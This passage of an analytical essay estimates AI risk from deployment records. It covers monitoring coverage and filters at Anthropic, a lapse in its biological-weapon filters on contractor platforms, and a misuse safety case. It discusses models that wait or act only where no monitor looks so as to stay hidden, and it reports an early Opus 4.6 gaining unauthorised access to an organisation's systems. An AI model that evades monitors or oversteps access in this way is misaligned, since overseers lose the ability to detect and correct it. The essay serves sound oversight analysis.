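The best reply is that five attempts is far too few. Millions of people use these models for all sorts of work, so even a few weeks of use can give a model with harmful tendencies a great many chances to show them. If a dangerous model made one attempt in ten million sessions on average, a billion sessions would produce about 100. Even if only one in ten became known, the chance of a clean record would be about 1 in 22,000. Varied use also helps, because some harmful behaviour may appear only in unusual circumstances, and a large public will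 probably encounter many of them.

Logs also help because reviewers can count the attempts that safeguards block, if somebody records them. Suppose five attempts are expected, safeguards block 80% of them, and reviewers recognise half of all attempts, blocked or not. Reviewers would then see 2.5 attempts on average, instead of the 0.5 they would see if only unblocked attempts were recorded. The chance of seeing none falls from 61% to 8%, and the likelihood ratio rises from 1.6 to 12.

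These points restore much of the argument's strength, at least for harm that could happen in ordinary conversations. Public sessions may be the wrong exposure to count for sabotage, because a person who asks for help with a tax return gives the model no opportunity to weaken Anthropic's safety research or tamper with the training of its successor. Those opportunities arise mostly inside AI companies, so the relevant record is of internal use, and the relevant observers are Anthropic's own monitors.

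In early 2026, that monitoring had large gaps. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, from 10% of use to nearly 100%. If a dangerous model made an average of five attempts in Claude Code, and the monitor caught every attempt it covered, 10% coverage would give the same 61% chance of detecting none. Full coverage would reduce that chance to 0.7%. Expanding the monitoring could therefore strengthen the argument more than many further months of use at the old coverage.

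By August, monitoring coverage was wider but still uneven. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's next risk report, one monitor checked the output of most internal users' sessions in the most common agent software. A second checked both requests and output in a quarter of the cases where the model might take a consequential action. A filter then reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers read about 50 cases a week.

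A filter like that can hide many attempts from reviewers. If the monitors flagged 90% of attempts and the filter kept 40% of those, reviewers would see 36% of attempts, and about one time in nine they would see none of five attempts. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

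### Models that wait

All of these calculations assume that a dangerous model keeps trying and that each attempt has its own chance of discovery, but either assumption could be false. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could decide it can't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after release.

A model that waits always has a clean record. If a share *w* of dangerous models would wait, a dangerous model has at least a *w* chance of a clean record, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ *w*. If one dangerous model in four would wait, the ratio is at most 4, and someone who starts with a 10% estimate of danger can't lower it below 2.7%, however many years of trouble-free use follow. The limit is the same if the model acts but always in a place that no monitor covers, because then either all of its attempts stay hidden or none do.

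The value of the clean record as evidence therefore depends largely on how plausible a patient, secretive model is. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that current models would adopt such a strategy without earlier models having tried it clumsily and been caught. It also cites its limited work on examining what happens inside the models. METR agreed with three of Anthropic's four main claims but gave a verdict of "uncertain" on the other, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment.

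Mowshowitz also objects that a model tries a harmful strategy only if the strategy might work, or if the model isn't capable enough to predict that it will fail. Models may therefore be able to do something harmful well before they do it, and a more capable model could have a cleaner record than a less capable one. If he is right, the visible failures that Anthropic expects as a warning might come from weaker models and then stop, which would look like progress.

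### A case that nobody had found yet

In January 2026, before METR wrote its sentence, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic did not find the transcripts until August.

The public record could still be as clean as METR thought, because this case arose in a cyber security test with the filters off. METR was writing about public deployment, where the filters were on.

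A long delay in finding an incident lowers the estimate of how quickly anyone would know about one. An incident that takes seven months to find won't appear in a record that is a few weeks old. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, makes a similar point about the earliest case then known, from April, which had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that the company's own systems would ever have caught these cases.

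Anthropic's second step relies on someone seeing the warning signs and recognising them, but in these tests the signs went unread in the company's own files. Serious incidents in public use might be noticed sooner, because more people, including those harmed, see what happens there than read a transcript archive.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". In its next report, published on 14 August, the company raised its rating of the corresponding risk, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic cited recent cyber security incidents.

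The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages. According to the model's published review, senior people had argued on both sides of the decision.

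Raising a rating because of uncertainty can be the right calculation. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and the chance would be 1 in 100 if the argument were unsound. Someone who is 99% sure of the argument should estimate the risk at about 2 in 10,000. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 95%, the estimate triples to about 6 in 10,000, even though the argument itself has not changed. Lipsitch and Inglesby made the same point about Fouchier's estimate of one in 33 billion years.

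Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty alone justifies "low", though he would lean towards "medium". He also notes that Anthropic could hardly have chosen "very low". Its August report claims that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low, and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

He doubts, though, that these labels have strict definitions. Without a number or range for each label, an outsider can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk is twice as high or 100 times as high, and no future record could show that either rating was wrong.

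### Eleven months without the filters

The August report included a second, separate revision about chemical and biological weapons, made because people had wrongly believed a safeguard was working.

Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In February, it listed these filters among its protections, together with manual vetting of users exempt from them. But The Next Web reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any platform where outside contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without checks that could have stopped even a less sophisticated attacker.

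A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nobody was reviewing the unfiltered conversations. In the correction formula, this one setting raised the failure probability to 1 and lowered the recording probability to nearly 0. The recorded rate would have been zero however much misuse there was.

Anthropic later had a Claude model read everything the contractors and staff had written in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have a harmful use as well as a legitimate one, but no clear misuse.

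By accident, then, Anthropic had a large sample of use without one safeguard, but little can be concluded from it. Misuse depends on who is asking, so it is better to count people than exchanges. By the rule of three, finding no misusers among 50,000 people is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 17,000, assuming the review would have found them all. At that rate, an imaginary service with 100 million users would have about 6,000 misusers. Contractors also aren't a random sample of the public, since they had jobs to do and knew that somebody might read their work.

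Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still revised its rating for February from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not considered these platforms. It also thought the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

A second failure on the same platforms supports that worry. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biological filters.

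Anyone who used Anthropic's record before April to estimate the risk without filters would have misdescribed the exposure, either by treating 133 million unfiltered exchanges as filtered or by leaving them out. Uncertainty about how often a filter fails wouldn't have accounted for this error, because testers measure the failure rate on traffic where the filter is running. The analyst would also have needed to know how much of the traffic did not pass through the filter.

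### Three estimates of misuse

Developers can also argue about misuse risk without waiting for incidents. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. It compares the risk without the assistant, with the assistant but no safeguards, and with both the assistant and safeguards.

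The developer first asks testers to get past the safeguards and measures how much effort it takes. It then uses that measurement in a model of how would-be attackers behave, to estimate how many the extra effort would deter. If someone finds an easier way around the safeguards after release, the developer can update the estimate straight away.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon.

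| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| With the assistant, no safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| With the assistant and safeguards that put off 90% of them | About 1 in 5,300 | 0.019 |

People deterred by the safeguards continue without the assistant, so they still succeed one time in 10,000. The assistant adds 0.009 successes a year with the safeguards and would add 0.09 without them.

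This avoids the hardest part of working back from a record, because the developer estimates the risk without safeguards directly and can test the safeguards by attacking them. But the developer still needs a basis for the first row. Too few people have succeeded to estimate it by counting successes, and a count of known plots leaves out those that nobody discovered. A real developer would have to combine such records with expert judgement about how many people try and how far they would get.

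The first figure is also a mitigated rate. People who try to make such a weapon today have to get past companies that screen DNA orders, laboratories that control who enters, and the police. If they succeed, doctors and health authorities may limit the harm. The rate "without the assistant" is the rate with all of these safeguards in place. It may also reflect the effect of other companies' AI assistants and their filters, since an attacker who gives up on one assistant can try another.

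That is the right starting point for deciding whether to release an assistant into the world as it is. It would be wrong if DNA companies had stopped screening, and it could mislead if the assistant helped people get around the screening, in which case the second row would have to include that effect. A developer who subtracted something extra for DNA screening would repeat Fouchier's mistake of counting a safeguard that the first figure already includes.

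Anthropic makes a related distinction in its February report. It considers both the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if the whole industry had models and practices like its own. The added risk can be small simply because other developers' models are already dangerous, so an assistant that adds little risk might still be unacceptable if the whole industry were like Anthropic.

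An error in the number of attempts distorts comparisons between the rows less than it distorts the totals. If 500 people a year were trying instead of 100, all three totals would be five times as high, but the safeguards would still remove nine-tenths of what the assistant adds. The ratio is easier to defend than the absolute risk, as is also true of Gryphon's estimates for influenza research.

The ratio is reliable only if attackers face the safeguards. Suppose one in ten of the people the safeguards would have deterred instead finds an unfiltered route, such as a job with a contractor. The share of attackers with full use of the assistant then rises from 10% to 19%, and the added risk nearly doubles, from 0.009 to 0.017 successes a year. Testers who attacked only the public version would never find that route.
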